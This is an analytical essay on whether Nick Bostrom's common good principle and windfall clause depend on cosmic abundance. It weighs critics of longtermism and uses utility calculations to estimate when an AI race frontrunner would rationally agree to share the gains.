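# Whether Bostrom's common good principle and windfall clause depend on cosmic abundance

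## What Bostrom proposed in 2014 and the reasons he gave

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Most of it concerns how machines might come to outthink people and why their makers might fail to control them. In the second-to-last chapter, Bostrom argues that everyone should benefit if the makers succeed. He calls this norm the common good principle, and developers could adopt it long before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first. A company could put it into practice with a windfall clause, an advance promise to share profits above a very high threshold.

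One of Bostrom's reasons is that the universe contains enough for every living person to have a galaxy. Others concern fairness, conflict and legitimacy, and have no obvious connection to space. Someone who thinks talk of galaxies is fantasy, or too uncertain to plan around, might have grounds to reject the whole proposal or only one argument for it, depending on what each reason assumes.

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field. He thinks a machine that reached roughly human level might then improve so quickly that no rival could catch up, which he calls an intelligence explosion. The project behind the machine could then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. If the project did dominate, the result would be a singleton, a world order with one top-level decision-maker. A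 singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI, as long as nobody else could overrule it. Nobody could force such a winner to share, either, which is a large part of why people are interested in promises made beforehand.

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy in space that a civilization starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. Bostrom had already written about it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he lamented that "our great common endowment of negentropy" (roughly, of usable energy) is running down unused. In *Superintelligence* he estimates that there is more than one vacant galaxy for each human alive, assuming the observable universe is as uninhabited as it looks. Only part of the observable universe is reachable, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away faster than any ship could follow. *Permanent Disempowerment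 is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's prospects alongside stronger AIs, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, or half a galaxy for each of eight billion people, but the difference does not affect Bostrom's argument.

### The principle and its two endnotes

Bostrom states the common good principle on page 254, where he writes that developers should build superintelligence solely to benefit everyone, and that it should serve "widely shared ethical ideals".

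Bostrom had practical reasons for proposing only a norm. In 2014 a formal worldwide collaboration looked hard to set up because few people took the prospect of superintelligence seriously, and a successful one might have sped up AI before anyone knew how to control it. A norm needed no treaty and would not have sped up AI. Bostrom imagined that responsible individuals and organizations would first adopt it as a voluntary moral commitment, that more would endorse it later, and that states would eventually write it into law and treaty. He conceded that someone would then have to turn the vague wording into specific requirements that outsiders could verify.

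In endnote 47, Bostrom explains that "humanity" in the common good principle is shorthand. He also wants due consideration for the well-being of animals and other sentient beings, including digital minds (minds that run on computers) that exist now or may come to exist. He adds that the principle does not allow a developer to substitute its own moral intuitions for those of the wider moral community.

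In the same note, Bostrom says he does not want the principle to rule out private ownership of superintelligent systems, or of the algorithms inside them, after the transition to superintelligence. He is agnostic about which legal and political system would work best in such a world. But he insists that, insofar as the way someone develops superintelligence determines which constitution follows, that constitution should serve everyone rather than whoever got there first. The principle therefore applies mostly to the choice of constitution. A later society with private ownership and a good deal of inequality could satisfy it, provided that its founders chose those arrangements because they benefited everybody.

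In the main text, the windfall clause's threshold is a sum of money, such as a trillion dollars of profit a year. In endnote 48, Bostrom suggests that drafters might set the threshold per person, or might let the winner keep somewhat more than an equal share of the excess so that it has a reason to go on producing. More radically, they could write the clause in terms of influence over humanity's future, or of how heavily a future singleton weighs each party's interests, instead of money. Replacing money makes sense if it stops being a measure of power once one party can overrule everyone else.

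Later statements of the same ideal are no more precise. In *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018), Berendt examined the Asilomar principles, a list that came out of a 2017 conference on beneficial AI. Principle 23 is close to Bostrom's sentence but adds that all humanity should benefit "rather than one state or organization". Berendt found its phrase "widely shared ethical ideals" underspecified. The wording gives no method for settling conflicts between ideals and is compatible with quite different distributions. A weak reading of such principles requires only that giant internet companies don't get everything, while a literal reading requires a benefit for every person on Earth. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found the same vagueness in ethics guidelines from around the world, which often mentioned promoting good but rarely defined it. The intended beneficiaries ranged from a company's customers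 to "all sentient creatures".

The common good principle rules out a winner who keeps everything, but it doesn't set how much everyone else gets. Any argument for a large share has to come from Bostrom's reasons for the principle.

### Six reasons in six pages

Bostrom's reasoning runs from page 249 to page 254:

1. **Fairness:** a project to build superintelligence endangers everybody, including people who never consented, so everybody should share the upside (p. 250).
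2. **More total good:** the expected amount of good seems greater if projects collaborate (p. 250).
3. **Less racing and conflict:** rivals who gain whoever wins have less reason to cut safety or attack each other (pp. 249–250).
4. **Self-interest:** when the pie is vast, a guaranteed share beats a tiny chance of owning all of it (p. 250).
5. **Legitimacy:** collaboration makes the eventual allocation of resources more legitimate (p. 253).
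6. **Early agreement:** parties can agree more easily while none of them knows who will win (p. 253).

Bostrom discusses self-interest for more than a page, with qualifications and several endnotes, but mentions legitimacy only in a phrase. He says he will say little about the moral case, and adds only that it need not rest on any egalitarian principle. His fairness argument, for example, starts from a risk externality, a danger that a project imposes on people who have no part in it and did not agree to it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with inequality as such could still accept this argument.

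The six reasons also support different conclusions. Fairness and self-interest are direct reasons to share the gains. Bostrom presents total good and legitimacy as benefits of collaboration, while early agreement is mainly a reason to make the promise soon. He gives several further reasons why collaboration would favor sharing. Sponsors want at least a fair share for themselves, so having more sponsors means more people get a share. A bigger group has more members with friends and relatives outside it, and is more likely to include at least one altruist who wants to benefit everyone. It would probably also operate under more public oversight, which makes it harder for a few programmers or investors to capture all the gains. Finally, as the group grows, its members have to give up less to include everyone else. If 90% of all people are already in the group, they would give up no more than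 10% of what they hold to provide the rest with an equal share.

Bostrom also argues that sharing encourages collaboration, since a credible promise to share gives rivals less to fight over. If both arguments hold, collaboration and sharing each make the other easier. He admits exceptions to the claim that collaboration leads to sharing. A small project run by an altruist could share with everyone, and oversight by a single government could end with one nation keeping all the gains.

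Very little of this mentions space. The calculation about the last 10% is a ratio, so the result is the same for a pie of any size. In these six pages, Bostrom appeals to cosmic abundance only in the argument from self-interest, where he calls the enormousness of the pie "the central fact". That argument also depends on resource-satiable preferences, meaning preferences that a limited amount of resources can almost fully meet, and he says that some people and some ethical theories don't have them.

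### The complaint about vast futures

The main reason to suspect that Bostrom's whole proposal depends on cosmic abundance is that so much of his other work does. *Superintelligence* ends by naming humanity's principal moral priority as the reduction of existential risk and a path toward a "compassionate and jubilant use" of the cosmic endowment. Bostrom is also one of the founders of longtermism, which AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions relative to present concerns. That is a critic's definition, and a stronger claim than some longtermists make. But a philosophy paper, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), also describes a dependence on scale. It lists Bostrom among longtermism's recent defenders and observes that all their defenses rely in some way on how enormous the far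 future could be.

The best-known attack comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. The acronym TESCREAL in the title of their 2024 paper stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements mostly look forward to a technological utopia. According to Torres's later summary, the paper's thesis is that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) emerged from these movements, whose core vision is of "posthumans" spreading from Earth across the universe. Gebru and Torres trace this vision to twentieth-century eugenics. They do not claim that everyone working on AGI holds these views, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper.

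Torres made the point about numbers most fully in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an essay that preceded the paper. The argument Torres attacks starts from an estimate, which Torres attributes to Bostrom, that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people. Most people who will ever live would then live in the far future, so anyone who wants to help as many people as possible should work to ensure that they come to exist. Safe AGI would make their existence much more likely, so longtermists founded the field of AI safety. On this view, the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be that those future people never exist, and the second worst would be the deaths of the eight billion people alive now. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Torres, Gebru recalls hearing a version of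 this argument more than ten years earlier, when someone told her that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important thing to work on, "because there will be so many people in the future".

The arithmetic really is that lopsided. Torres quotes a calculation in which Bostrom gives a mere 1% chance to a future of 10^52 digital lives, and then values a cut in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-20. Multiplying through gives

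10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30 expected lives.

Bostrom states the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, which understates what these inputs give by a factor of ten billion. Torres worries about what people might think they are permitted to do for stakes that large, and asks what would be "off the table".

This objection has force against one way of ranking causes, but it doesn't carry over directly to sharing, and the essay does not discuss how to divide the gains from AI. The calculation above multiplies a tiny reduction in risk by the size of a huge future, which assumes that a trillion lives are worth a trillion times as much as one. Bostrom's argument from self-interest instead assumes that people stop caring much about further gains once they have enough, so a small share of a huge total will satisfy them. Bostrom notes that this argument gives utilitarians no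 reason to accept a guaranteed share, because they value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one. This argument for sharing therefore fails on the moral outlook that Torres objects to.

The large numbers affect the common good principle in one place, endnote 47, which extends consideration to digital minds that may come to exist. If 10^58 of them may exist, and each counts as much as a person, then the people alive today are a tiny fraction of those the principle is supposed to benefit. Bostrom asks for "due consideration", which falls short of an equal share, and in his example the windfall is divided evenly among all of humanity. Jacobin (2025) repeats Torres's claim that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans, and a critic who believes this could still see a promise to benefit "humanity" plus digital minds as a loophole.

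Other critics object to the language of universal benefit regardless of how large the future will be. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, says on its page for *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the movement to build AGI uses talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power. The journalist Karen Hao told Democracy Now! that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, could not outspend Google for researchers, so he chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission to attract talent and public goodwill. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In The Diplomat's *Why AI Companies Are Modern Day Empires* (2025), Hao compares such missions to the civilizing missions of empires and argues that AI's optimists and pessimists both conclude that their own side must control AGI.

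If Hao is right, a company's promise to benefit everyone is weak evidence that it will. That matters a great deal for windfall clauses, but it matters just as much if the prize is a larger share of the software market as if it is a galaxy. Critics sometimes blur this complaint with one about longtermism. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) contends that AGI's promoters use longtermist ethics to justify sacrifices today, citing as one example the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down will cost lives. But the deaths Andreessen mentions are from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, which kill people now. Ozy Brennan, replying to the TESCREAL charge in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the concept can bring out the philosophy behind debates in Silicon Valley, but notes how little Andreessen has in common with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow "TESCREAList"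 who wants to halt AI research indefinitely. People who share a picture of the far future can evidently disagree about what to do about AI, and there is no reason to expect them to agree about who should get the proceeds.

### Taking away the galaxies, then the growth

We can test whether Bostrom's proposals depend on cosmic abundance by removing his premises one at a time. The first case keeps all his assumptions. In the second, space is out of reach or already occupied, and superintelligence only makes the economy on Earth tens of times larger. In the third, there is no such growth either, and the winner merely captures a large part of what the world already produces. In each case, we can ask which of his reasons still hold and how much sharing each one supports: an equal split, a modest guaranteed share, or only compensation for the risk.

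Bostrom put gross world product (GWP), the total annual economic output of the world, at about $60 trillion. It has grown since, but the figure will do for orders of magnitude. Divided among the seven billion people of the time, it gives these shares:

| Scale | What there is to divide | Equal share per person |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic scale | The cosmic endowment | Roughly a galaxy |
| Planetary growth | Tens of times today's GWP | About $250,000 a year, at thirty times |
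| Present scale | Today's GWP | About $8,500 a year |

The human scale includes both present scale and planetary growth. Bostrom's example of a windfall threshold is a trillion dollars of annual profit. That is less than 2% of his figure for gross world product, so a firm could cross it without resources from space.

The reason from total good shows how the test works. At the cosmic scale, almost any reduction in the risk of catastrophe outweighs almost anything else. If humanity stays on Earth and only the eight billion people now alive count, a reduction of 10^-20 is worth less than a billionth of one life, but a reduction of one percentage point is still worth 80 million lives in expectation. This holds at both planetary growth and present scale, because the stake is lives, not output. Counting future generations raises the figure even if humanity never leaves Earth. Torres mentions that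 humanity could in theory last another billion years here. With eight billion people alive at a time and lives of eighty years, that makes about 10^17 lives, so giving up space does not by itself refute longtermism.

Counting only living people weakens Bostrom's case in one respect. He lists reduced haste among the benefits of collaboration, but living people could benefit from haste if superintelligence could extend lives indefinitely. In another endnote he supposes, purely for illustration, that 1% of the population dies each year and that the intelligence explosion carries a 20% risk of extinction. Those now alive might then accept a 21% risk to have it a year sooner. By the same reasoning, a collaboration that delays superintelligence by a year has to cut the risk by about one percentage point for them to break even. At human scale, then, total good favors collaboration only if it appreciably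 improves safety, and favors sharing only to the extent that it brings in collaborators.

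## Why self-interest would prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble

Bostrom's argument from self-interest starts by comparing a guaranteed galaxy's worth of resources with a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a billion galaxies. Both are worth one galaxy on average, so someone who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer either. Bostrom thinks most people would much rather have the guaranteed galaxy. He concludes that self-interest should generally favor deals that guarantee each person a share, even if the share is a tiny fraction of the total.

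Half of this argument was already in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper about what goals to give a superintelligent machine. Bostrom argued that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the machine's help. If the benefits were vast enough, the exact division would matter less than making sure that everybody got something, because even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life. Bostrom did not discuss a gamble in that paper, which was addressed to designers who wanted to do good and warned them against a machine that served only its creators or the people who commissioned it. *Superintelligence* adds that selfish creators might also want to share, because they could lose the race.

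Bostrom repeated the point about vast benefits in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which proposes that investors from all over the world should own the companies building AGI. He writes that people could meet most of their personal needs many times over with either 1,000 galaxies or 10 solar systems, apart from any need to outrank others. But this time he lists ways the argument could fail. Other civilizations might have a claim to the same galaxies, or the universe might be a simulation. And even if 10 solar systems would satisfy everybody, the prospect may not seem realistic enough beforehand to comfort anyone, so some actors might still take desperate measures to get a larger share. That is a serious problem for an argument from self-interest, because people have to accept the argument before the race is over, and negotiators who don't believe in the galaxies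 won't make concessions in return for a share of them. The argument would be much stronger if it also worked with smaller prizes.

### At equal odds, the Earth is enough

In endnote 39, Bostrom concedes that diminishing returns seem to set in at a much smaller scale than a galaxy. He describes two smaller lotteries. The first offers a choice between a single star for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of a galaxy of a billion stars. The second offers a choice between a billionth of Earth's resources for certain and the same chance of the entire planet. He expects most people to take the sure prize both times. On his figure of $60 trillion for gross world product, the sure prize in the second lottery is worth $60,000 a year.

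The reason has nothing to do with the size of the prize. Economists describe preferences like these with a utility function u(x), the value that a person places on having resources x. If each additional unit is worth a bit less than the one before, the graph of u gets flatter as x grows. Let w be what the person has now, R the total gains from superintelligence, and s the fraction of the gains on offer as a guaranteed share. If the person's chance of winning everything is also s, then

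u(w + sR) > s · u(w + R) + (1 − s) · u(w).

The left side is the value of the guaranteed share, and the right side is the value of the gamble. The inequality follows from the definition of a curve that flattens, so although a larger R raises the stakes, the guaranteed share is better whether R is a year of today's output or every reachable star.

So at equal odds, any diminishing returns at all are enough. Bostrom says that his argument presupposes resource-satiable preferences, but this version needs less than that. Somebody who would always like more money, and merely likes the second million a little less than the first, would take the share too. The only people without a reason to take it are those with linear preferences, on which twice the resources are always worth twice as much. They are indifferent. (Anyone who positively enjoys long odds would take the ticket. Bostrom offers no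 evidence about how common such people are.)

### A frontrunner with better odds

Equal odds are a special case, though. With eight billion people alive, an equal share is about one eight-billionth of the total. Most people's chance of owning a superintelligence is lower than that, so they gain from any deal that includes them. A frontrunner, the firm or state most likely to build superintelligence first, has much better odds and would give up much more by signing. Its signature also matters most, because those who lose the race would have no windfall to share.

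Suppose, to begin with, that the frontrunner is one person, who would own everything that the leading project won. If this person refuses to share, they end up with w + R with probability p and keep only w otherwise. If they sign, they get w + sR for certain. Signing is at least as good as refusing when

p ≤ p\* = [u(w + sR) − u(w)] / [u(w + R) − u(w)].

The threshold p\* is the highest chance of winning at which the frontrunner would still take the guaranteed share. If p\* is 16%, a frontrunner with a 10% chance of winning should take the share, and one with a 30% chance should refuse it.

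Let w = 1 be today's average share of the world's resources, and let everyone receive an equal share of the gains. At present scale, the gains equal today's total. For planetary growth, the table uses gains of 75 times today's total. This figure comes from *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, in which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) calculated how large the world economy would have to be for 5% of it to give every person $40,000 a year. Their answer was about $6 quadrillion, roughly six doublings from $81 trillion in 2017. An equal share of that is about $800,000 a year.

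The cosmic figure is much rougher. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that between 10^18 and 10^20 stars are reachable. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times the power humanity uses, so 10^20 Suns would supply about 2 × 10^33 times today's consumption, which the table rounds up to 10^34. Energy is a crude stand-in for wealth, but the results hardly depend on it.

| How the frontrunner values resources | Present scale (gains of 1) | Planetary growth (gains of 75) | Cosmic scale (gains of 10^34) |
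|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion |
| Square root | 0.0005% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Logarithmic | 3% | 16% | 77% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 50% | 98.7% | nearly 100% |
| Bounded, 1 − exp(−x/10) | 9.5% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

The entries are values of p\*, and the first four rows are ordered from the slowest diminishing returns to the fastest. With linear preferences, doubling a person's wealth leaves the value of their next dollar unchanged. With square-root preferences, doubling cuts that value to about 71%, with logarithmic preferences to a half, and with a relative risk aversion of 2 to a quarter. The last row describes someone whose satisfaction has a ceiling. Today's average share would bring them about a tenth of the way to that ceiling, and fifty times as much would bring them more than 99% of the way.

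Diminishing returns aren't always enough to make someone prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. Someone with square-root preferences gets less from each additional galaxy and would accept Bostrom's lottery deal at equal odds, but would rather gamble on owning everything if the chance of winning were better than about 1 in 90,000. Once the gains dwarf present wealth, a bigger universe doesn't change this threshold, because it multiplies the value of the guaranteed share and the value of the jackpot by the same factor. For these preferences, p\* then settles at the square root of s, and R drops out of the formula.

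With a relative risk aversion of 2, or with the bounded function, the frontrunner's satisfaction has an upper limit, and an equal share of planetary growth brings it close to that limit. Even a frontrunner who is 95% sure of winning would then agree to share equally, and galaxies would add almost nothing. This result does require a much bigger economy than today's, because at the present scale these frontrunners would refuse even if their odds of winning were only 60%.

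Only the logarithmic row changes much between planetary growth and the cosmic scale, rising from 16% to 77%. A frontrunner with a 50% chance of winning would refuse an equal share of a world economy 76 times the size of today's but accept an equal share of the cosmic endowment. Even this increase is small relative to the amount of space involved. With a hundredth as many stars, the figure would still be 76%, and raising it to 90% would take gains of about 10^89 times today's total, far more than the reachable universe could supply.

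For a person of average wealth who is offered an equal share, cosmic abundance barely affects the choice between that share and a gamble if their preferences are linear or strongly satiable. It matters mainly when their preferences are close to logarithmic, meaning that their wants level off slowly but never stop.

### Which row real people belong in

How quickly people's wants run out is an empirical question, but two sources help show which rows are realistic. Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even with $10,000 added for winning. He models this caution with a relative risk aversion of 0.26 for healthy years of life, a typical value in health economics.

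This aversion is fairly mild and lies between the linear and square-root rows. Someone with it would turn down the coin flip for twice the lifespan but accept it for about 2.6 times. If superintelligence let people buy more years of life at a constant price, and they wanted money only for that, the frontrunner would refuse an equal share whenever their chance of winning was above roughly 1 in 20 million. Bostrom uses the figure to study when to launch superintelligence, not how to divide the proceeds, and money today buys very few additional years. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that a selfish frontrunner is close to satiable.

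In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) gives a reason to place people further down the table. He imagines two parties that each hold half of the world's resources. With logarithmic utility, raising one's share from 50% to 90% adds about 0.59 to utility, however rich the world is. If the world becomes a thousand times richer, keeping half brings a gain of 6.9, and taking the larger share would add less than a tenth to that gain. If the world becomes only 50% richer, keeping half brings a gain of 0.41, which is less than the 0.59 added by taking the larger share.

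Drexler also thinks that the logarithm understates how much people care about a first improvement. It treats a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but most people would want the first far more. If he is right, many people belong nearer the lower rows, where planetary growth is enough. But he explains this by saying that the value people place on a prize depends on how rich they already are. Someone who has become enormously rich may start to care about doubling that wealth, which is a reason to sign early and to doubt that the winner will pay.

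### Billionaires, states and pairs of rivals

The first table makes the frontrunner an ordinary person, and real frontrunners are not. Holding preferences at logarithmic and still offering each living person an equal share, p\* depends heavily on who the frontrunner is:

| Frontrunner | Present scale | Planetary growth | Cosmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with average wealth | 3% | 16% | 77% |
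| One person with 100,000 times the average | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 75% |
| A state the size of the United States | 9.5% | 45% | 96% |
| One of two equal blocs that divide the world | 63% | 86% | 99% |

The very rich person has an income of about a billion dollars a year, so the $800,000 that an equal share of planetary growth would add gives them little reason to sign. This is true even with faster diminishing returns. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and planetary growth, the gamble is better for the average person only if the chance of winning exceeds 98.7%, but for the billionaire this threshold is less than 0.1%. At the cosmic scale, it is nearly 100% for both. So the conclusion that galaxies add nothing for strongly satiable people doesn't hold for those who are already far richer than everybody else, as several people who run AI companies are.

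For the state, the table uses the figures in Bostrom's 2025 paper, which put the United States at 4.2% of the world's population and 26% of its output. It assumes that the government values resources as its average citizen would, and that winning means winning for the whole country. An equal split per head then gives the state 4.2% of the gains, far more than one person's share of one part in eight billion. Even a state with linear preferences would sign if its chance of winning were 4.2% or less. With logarithmic preferences, including galaxies in the gains raises that threshold from 45% to 96%, which matters because a leading state might well put its chances somewhere in between.

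Cosmic abundance matters least to the two blocs. If each would receive half, planetary growth is enough to make a contender with an 80% chance of winning agree to share. The extreme numbers in Bostrom's lottery come largely from assuming that a single person wins the universe for themselves alone.

A deal doesn't have to offer equal shares either. Bostrom's endnote on the windfall clause already allows the winner to keep somewhat more than an equal part. We can solve the formula for the smallest guaranteed share that a frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning would accept. With logarithmic preferences, a frontrunner of average wealth would accept 10% of the gains at present scale, 7% with planetary growth and 0.004% at the cosmic scale. With a relative risk aversion of 2, they would accept about nine times today's average income on top of what they already have, whatever the scale. Either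 way, most of the gains would be left for other people, even with no growth.

States would demand a larger share. The American-sized state with logarithmic preferences and the same 90% odds would require at least 82% of the gains at present scale and 57% at planetary growth, but only about 0.03% at the cosmic scale. At human scale, self-interest might therefore support a deal in which a confident state keeps the larger part. Such a state would be content with an equal split only if the gains were something like the cosmic endowment.

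Self-interest also doesn't determine who receives the rest. A frontrunner gains from a deal with rivals because a rival might win. People with no chance of winning have nothing to offer, and any share they receive reduces what the contenders keep. Two leading states could insure each other and leave out everybody else. Bostrom's conclusion that the deal should cover each person on Earth needs another reason, such as generosity, fairness, or the fact that including outsiders takes very little from the contenders when the total is large enough.

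### What the formula assumes

The calculation is based on the assumptions that the winner takes everything, that losers keep what they have now, and that the winner honors the promise. Relaxing the first two assumptions changes the numbers considerably.

The winner might not take everything. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that several actors might achieve advanced AI within a short time of each other, or that espionage and independent discovery might prevent anyone from monopolizing it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Their measure of the winner's advantage runs from 0, where coming first brings no special benefit, to 1, where the winner takes all. Lowering it makes both states more willing to pause.

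A smaller advantage from winning weakens the self-interested case for a deal to share. If losers would benefit anyway, through cheaper goods or better medicine, people have less to fear from losing, and insurance against it is worth less. Suppose that at planetary growth each loser would end up with half of an equal share even without a promise to share. The logarithmic threshold for a person of average wealth would then fall from 16% to about 3%.

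Losers might also end up much worse off than they are now. A singleton could take their property or their freedom, and automation alone could destroy the value of their labor. If losing meant falling to a thousandth of one's present wealth, the same threshold would rise from 3% to 26% at present scale and from 16% to 33% at planetary growth, but only from 77% to 79% at the cosmic scale. This person would therefore have more reason to sign at present scale if losing meant ruin (26%) than at planetary growth if losing were harmless (16%). Someone arguing from self-interest without mentioning space could reasonably emphasize the risk of ruin.

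The third assumption is the most doubtful, since nobody could force a dominant winner to pay.

### Insurance behind a veil of ignorance

Bostrom and colleagues describe the same bargain as a kind of insurance. Homeowners pay into a common fund because none of them knows whose house will burn down. Similarly, nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. Since most actors value additional wealth less as they get richer, nearly all should welcome a scheme that redistributes some of the gains of whoever turns out to be lucky.

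Bostrom and colleagues call this uncertainty a veil of ignorance, a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their class, wealth or talents. Rawls's veil is a thought experiment that hides everything about a person's own position. The uncertainty around superintelligence is real but only partial. Everyone knows which country they live in and roughly how far ahead its laboratories are, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that some places look less likely than others to produce the winner. An actual frontrunner therefore has grounds for thinking that it is ahead, which nobody behind Rawls's veil would have.

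Investors can already buy some of this insurance by holding shares in many of the contenders, but Bostrom and colleagues explain why that may fall short. Some start-ups and private companies don't sell shares to the public, and a country that depends heavily on one industry can't easily hedge against its decline. Technology may also change faster than investors can move their money, so that they miss most of the growth in a new kind of asset before they recognize its value. Some people will deliberately make large, risky bets, and one of those bets could win. A promise to share would cover losses that a diversified portfolio can't, and it would also protect people who have no investments.

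The argument applies to power as well as wealth. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Both options give control over one life on average, so the choice has the same structure as the galaxy lottery. This version of the argument doesn't depend on economic growth or space travel, because each person already has a life to control. It supports guaranteed rights rather than a payment.

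Like any insurance, the scheme has to be in place before the outcome is known. A frontrunner who signs at p = 0.1 gives up a small chance of everything, while one who signs at p = 0.99 gives up a near-certain win for little in return. Bostrom notes that uncertainty about who will win shrinks as the race nears its end, which may make it harder to appeal to the frontrunner's self-interest. The first table shows that this could happen early. With logarithmic preferences and planetary growth, a person of average wealth would stop accepting an equal share once their chance of winning passed 16%.

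*The Tragedy of Productivity* is more optimistic about frontrunners. It concedes that an actor who expects to win might rationally prefer to race, but argues that having the most resources today doesn't guarantee winning, and that the outcome is so uncertain that even the current leaders face expected losses from an uncoordinated race. But uncertainty alone doesn't establish this. A leader with a 60% chance of winning is still very uncertain of the outcome, and whether it should sign depends on its preferences, the share it is offered and how bad losing would be. The paper also considers the risk that racing causes a catastrophe for everyone, which gives the leader a separate reason to cooperate.

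Beliefs about the odds matter as much as the odds themselves. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump insisting that the United States leads China and everyone else in AI and will continue to do so. They reply that at most one party can win a race to superintelligence and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. They add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, so two rivals could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

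The same overconfidence could prevent a bargain. Suppose that the two equal blocs in the second table each put their own chances of winning at 90%, which can't be true of both. At planetary growth, the threshold is 86%, so both would refuse to sign, although at least one of them has no better than even odds and ought to accept. If both believed that growth would reach the cosmic scale, the threshold would be 99% and both would sign.

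Roussel and colleagues find a similar result in their model. When the states are nearly certain what it takes to develop superintelligence, a confident frontrunner may race. With moderate uncertainty, pausing becomes rational over a wider range of conditions, since neither state can be sure of winning a race. This further supports Bostrom's advice to agree early, although a pause is not an agreement to share and the model includes no data on how governments behave.

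Early agreement also has a weakness, because a frontrunner's odds can improve after it signs. If its chance of winning rises from 10% to 95%, it has the same selfish reason to break the promise as it would have had to refuse to sign at 95%.

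## Whether human wants run out and what sharing would cost the winner

A winner who no longer cares about further gains has little reason to break a promise to share them. Keeping the promise is also easier if everyone else has limited wants, because the winner can then satisfy them with a small part of the total. But either could be true without the other. The winner might have unlimited wants even if the other eight billion people would each be satisfied with a house and a pension. Most of the evidence on how much people want is about the general population, not about anyone in the winner's position.

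Bostrom writes only that ordinary selfish preferences "appear to be relatively resource-satiable", and he immediately gives exceptions. Utilitarians are one, since their preferences are linear in resources. He adds in an endnote that theories of this kind run into difficulties if the universe is infinite, or if the finite numbers become ridiculously large, so it's unclear how far their adherents should extend this linear reasoning. People who care about rank are another exception. If several people each want to top the Forbes list of the richest, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

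### Buying more life

The most serious exception involves ordinary selfish people. A billionaire today doesn't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, and beyond a certain point the rich have little left to buy except airplanes, boats, art and a fourth or fifth house. Bostrom points out that this could change if minds ran on computers. Somebody a thousand times richer could then buy a thousand times as much computing power and experience a thousand times as many years of life, and might be able to buy mental capacity too. As long as each additional dollar bought as much of these things as the last, it would make more sense than it does now to want unlimited wealth.

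Physical limits might eventually stop money from buying a longer life. Later moments of a life include memories of earlier ones, so a longer life takes more computing steps in sequence, which extra machines running in parallel can't provide. A bigger computer loses time because signals between its parts can't exceed the speed of light, quantum effects limit how small engineers can make one, and a dense enough computer would become a black hole. Money could still buy any number of copies of a person, but Bostrom doubts that most people would value each new copy as much as the last.

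He doesn't estimate how much a person could spend before reaching these limits. If it is more than an equal share of planetary growth, people who wanted longer digital lives would still compete for resources at human scale, and only something like the cosmic endowment could satisfy them all. Digital life would then make the argument from self-interest depend more on space, because people would need more to have enough.

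Bostrom also doubts that people would value extra years of life linearly, even if they could buy them without limit. He imagines a choice between 2,000 extra years for certain and a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, with every year equally good. The gamble yields 3,000 years on average, but he thinks most people would take the certain 2,000.

Bostrom is probably right, but his example requires very little risk aversion. Anyone with a relative risk aversion above about 0.15 would take the sure years. His later figure of 0.26 is enough, although a frontrunner with that value would still refuse an equal share unless their odds of winning were tiny. So people can choose the sure years and still be far from satiable, because they value each additional thousand years only a bit less than the previous thousand and keep wanting more.

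Some people say they want to live much less than 2,000 years. The Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* reports that Matthew Hornsey and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions how long they would ideally live. The average answer was 90 years. When they imagined a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose only to 120. The median ideal IQ was about 130, well short of genius. A second study of 5,650 people in 27 countries had similar results.

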